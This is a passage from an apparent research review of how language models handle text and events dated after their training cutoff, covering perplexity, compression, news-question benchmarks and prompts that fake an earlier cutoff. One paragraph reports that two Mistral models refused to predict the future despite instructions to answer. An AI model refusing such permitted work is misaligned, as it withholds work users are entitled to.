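A larger model trained only on old text could settle this. Luo and colleagues suggest showing such models later events and watching how they respond, and Kocur's eight prompts are a small start. None of these projects reports giving a base model a newspaper page dated after its cutoff, sampling many continuations and sorting them. Talkie's base version could already be tested this way on pages dated 1935 or 1950, with pages dated 1925 for comparison. In April 2026 its developers were training a successor at about the level of GPT-3, and they estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model like the one behind the first ChatGPT. Such a model would still be several generations behind current ones. Its training text would also include no web pages, so a date at the top of a page would indicate a newspaper, a letter or a minute book.

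## Performance on real text and events from after the cutoff

Researchers can also test ordinary models on text from after their cutoff by waiting for that text to be written. By 2023, they could measure how well a base model with a 2020 cutoff predicted three years of later news. They could also ask chat models about recent events and count the correct answers. Both tests show how well a model anticipates later events, and so how accurate its continuation of a future-dated page could be, although neither has the model write one.

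### Articles up to two years newer than the training data

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss on newer text with a base model of 287 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The time-split version was trained only on documents up to September 2017. The control version was trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. Both versions were then tested on the same documents from those two years, which were in neither training set. The control is needed because loss also changes from month to month for other reasons, such as document length.

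| Test collection | Share of control's training data from 2018–19 | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, time-split | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Research abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The 16% increase in perplexity comes from a comparison in which over a third of the control's training text was from the test period, so it partly reflects how much the control gained from that text. The increase also looks larger in perplexity, which is an exponential measure, than in bits per word, where it is about 5% (from 4.20 to 4.42).

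The gap widened as the test documents got further from 2017. It grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle articles. The time-split model did badly on people whose positions had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo. Putting a year label in front of the text would probably not have helped much, since doing so removed only a small part of the loss in the T5 experiments.

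The researchers also identified 287 words that were common in the test documents but rare or absent in the older training data, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", the surname of New Zealand's new prime minister. The time-split model's perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words. At a new word's first appearance in an article, perplexity was 695, which is like choosing among 695 equally likely words. At the second appearance, it fell to 76 if the first was still within the text the model could use. If the first was too far back, perplexity at the second was over 2,700.

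A model can therefore reuse a new name that it could not have predicted. If someone writes a 2035 news header that mentions an invented president, a good continuation will probably mention that president again. The model would be copying the name from the prompt, so the repetition isn't evidence of whom it would predict as president if the header didn't name one.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a time-split model with 60% more parameters. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its disadvantage grew at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control model predicted new articles better than it did. A 60% increase is too small to show what happens with models hundreds of times larger. Continued training on new articles as they appeared slowed the decline but made the model worse on old ones.

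Outdated training data harmed some abilities but not others. The researchers fine-tuned models with different cutoffs to name government officials, then asked who held each office in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the cutoff moved further back. But when a model was given the relevant news article and only had to find the answer in it, a version trained on data through 2008 did as well on 2009 articles as one trained on data through 2009.

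### LLaMA and Llama 2 after their different cutoffs

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 larger base models on text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023. They measured how small a file each model could compress the text into. Better prediction gives a smaller file, so the score contains the same information as perplexity.

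Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 offer the clearest comparison. Most of LLaMA's training data came from web crawls that ended in 2020, and Llama 2's data ended in September 2022. On BBC front-page news, the two did about equally well up to January 2020. LLaMA then got much worse, while Llama 2 stayed level until its own cutoff and then also declined sharply. Both were tested on the same articles, so a general change in the news can't explain why their performance diverged in 2020.

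The table uses published compression rates to show how much larger the compressed files were for text from 2023 than for text from 2017 to 2022. Gzip is a compression program with no training data, so its row shows whether the text itself became harder to compress.

| Base model or program | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +4% | +5% | +7% | −1% |
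| LLaMA 65B | +31% | +10% | +14% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | +18% | +11% | +8% | −1% |
| Gzip | 0% | +2% | −10% | 0% |

The earlier period includes text from after LLaMA's cutoff, so the table probably understates LLaMA's loss.

The larger LLaMA model's compression worsened more than the 7B model's on the newer text, probably because it had memorized more of the old text. It compressed the older Wikipedia articles to 3.6% of their original size and the 2023 versions to 4.7%, while the 7B model compressed them to 7.4% and 7.8%. A bigger model thus predicts new text better, but its performance can also drop more between old and new text.

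Research papers from 2023 were no harder to predict than older ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because academic writing styles change little. *Mind the Gap* found an 8% loss on research abstracts, but that figure compares an outdated model with a more recent one, whereas the comparison here is between old and new papers for the same model. Abstracts also pack a paper's newest terms into a few sentences, while full papers contain long stretches of standard prose.

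Most of what makes a news article predictable did not change between 2020 and 2023. LLaMA 65B compressed BBC news from 2023, published after its training cutoff, to 8.0% of its original size. Llama 2 70B, with more than two additional years of training data, compressed it to 7.4%, and gzip compressed it to 37%.

However, in both studies the model predicts each word from the real words before it. If it wrongly predicts that a minister will stay in office, the article gives the correct outcome within a sentence, and the rest becomes easier to predict. A model that continues a bare header gets no such corrections and has to build on whatever it has already written, so its low loss on real articles doesn't mean that it could have written them.

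### Questions from the daily news

To test predictions about events, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates new questions from the news every day. The main steps are:

1. Software selects six articles a day from US outlets such as CNN and NPR.
2. OpenAI models summarize each article and write two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions about its news.
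3. The models add three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. Another check removes weak questions, including those that people could already have answered before the article appeared.

The published analysis uses 31,510 questions from 2020 to 2024. The models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for four of the eight models. The first three are post-trained, but the fourth's name could refer to either the base or the post-trained version.

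| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it. Other models lost accuracy more gradually. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell more slowly after its cutoff than before it on these questions, but faster on the yes-or-no ones. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, so little can be concluded from a decline that starts a few months before or after one.

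Many models also got worse around September 2021, including those with much later cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining data contains too much text from before that date, or because more websites have since blocked crawlers. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because older OpenAI models wrote and checked most of the questions. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated model can bias the questions and the wrong answer choices.

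A correct answer about events after the cutoff doesn't always require foresight. One question is how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had worked out many years earlier. Another is how much Apple's shares would be up for the year by the end of June 2024, and a model can rule out one of the options, 149.5%, without knowing anything about 2024. GPT-4's accuracy of 52% on four-option questions therefore doesn't mean that it foresaw half of the news.

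Refusals lowered some scores. The models sometimes declined to predict the future even though the prompt told them to answer, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. This pushed two Mistral models below 50% on the yes-or-no questions. The refusals suggest that these two were post-trained versions.

The researchers then gave the models five news articles related to each question, all published before the event. Newer articles generally improved accuracy, but accuracy dropped for events after the newest available article. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its training cutoff than with no articles. Accuracy still generally declined over the years, even with the articles.

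Even when given the article containing the answer, most models got slightly worse over time, from around 90% accuracy. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of language and the world were out of date. That may be part of the reason, but changes in the questions could produce the same trend, and a model one year out of date showed no loss on the reading test in *Mind the Gap*.

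These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) briefly reviews newer live benchmarks, which test models on events that have not yet happened when the model answers. The outcomes can't be in a model's pretraining data, whatever its cutoff.

### Why a pretended cutoff is not a real one

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore what it learned after a past date and then test it on what happened next. They could test future-dated documents the same way, for example by telling a 2024 model that its knowledge ends in 2010, asking for a newspaper page from 2015 and comparing it with the real news. The page would probably look impressive because the model's training data includes news from 2015.

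Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, state the difficulty formally. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on all available text, and θₜ the parameters that the same training would have produced from text up to date t. The researcher wants the answer θₜ would give, but only has θ. An instruction changes the model's input but not θ. A correct "forecast" from θ could come from skill or memory, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A wrong one doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may be imitating a poor forecaster.

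In one study's main example, researchers told GPT-4o, a post-trained model with an October 2023 cutoff, to ignore all information from after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between then and its real cutoff. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. That figure is rough because few such quarters had passed, but the near-perfect record on earlier quarters clearly came from memory.

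Removing names and dates from a text does not reliably hide its source or date. GPT-4o identified the company, year and quarter of a furniture company's earnings call even after researchers replaced the names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. If strong models can date a page from its content, putting a false date at the top may not make them continue it as if it were written then.

A model's memory of later events can also affect its answers without supplying them directly. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found suggestive evidence that later figures influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of past economic figures, even when the prompt told the model to ignore the later figures. The same post-trained model gave estimates for dates up to 2027, despite a 2024 cutoff, and its written reasoning showed that it was forecasting. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*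 (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorization.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports where instructions work and where they fail, again with post-trained models. Some of its questions are directly about a fact that changed, such as who is president. Others are about a word's older meaning, such as what "tiktok" meant in 2010. The rest are about facts that a later event changed indirectly. For example, with a 2018 cutoff, the correct answer is that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened. The table shows how often the instruction succeeded for one of the two prompts tested.

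| Post-trained model | Direct facts | Word meanings | Indirectly changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |

A model like GPT-4o can therefore name the right president for 2018 while its predictions still depend on the pandemic. The last two models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on the indirect questions but still failed many of them.

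*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved the results by having the model first restate its pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead lowered it to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that reasoning aloud brings up later events. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the better results of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason rather than prompted to.

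Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B, another post-trained model, whether historical events had ever occurred, while prompting it to pretend its cutoff was in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The correct answer was always no, which the model gave in 72% of cases with the plain instruction and about 90% with the best prompt.

*ExAnte*, a benchmark by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), includes tasks closer to writing a document. In one, models give facts about a Wikipedia topic as they stood on an earlier date. In another, they name notable research papers that had already appeared by then. GPT, Gemini and Claude models often included later information with every prompting strategy tested, and did so more often when the pretended cutoff was close to the event.

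These experiments all use instructions. Prompting a base model with a newspaper header dated 2015 would have much the same problem, because a model trained on text up to 2023 can recall the news from 2015. To test extrapolation, researchers need events from after the model's real cutoff, or a point-in-time model.

### How much of a future page a model could get right

Suppose a base model with a December 2023 cutoff continues the *Harbor Ledger* header about the Federal Reserve's December 2028 meeting. The compression results suggest that it would correctly predict most of the real report's form, including the committee's vote, a rate range a quarter of a point wide, and the chair taking questions afterwards. These patterns carry over because they change slowly. Outdated models do worst on details like the new chair's name, the size of the cut and the strike behind it.

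Average loss hides this difference because a news report has far more ordinary words than new names. A generated page could be worded much like the real one and still get every important fact wrong. A model might do better on a research paper, since more of the text is standard method and explanation, but it would have the same problem with new terms and results.

Factual accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a page reads as genuine. A report that invents a chair and a dock strike can be completely wrong about 2028 and still read like news from that year, while a cautious forecast can name the right chair and be obviously speculative. Multiple-choice tests are further limited because the question supplies the subject. For example, one Daily Oracle question is which of four named New York Mets players would go on the injured list before a game in May 2024. A model given only that day's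 sports header would have to bring up an injury unprompted.
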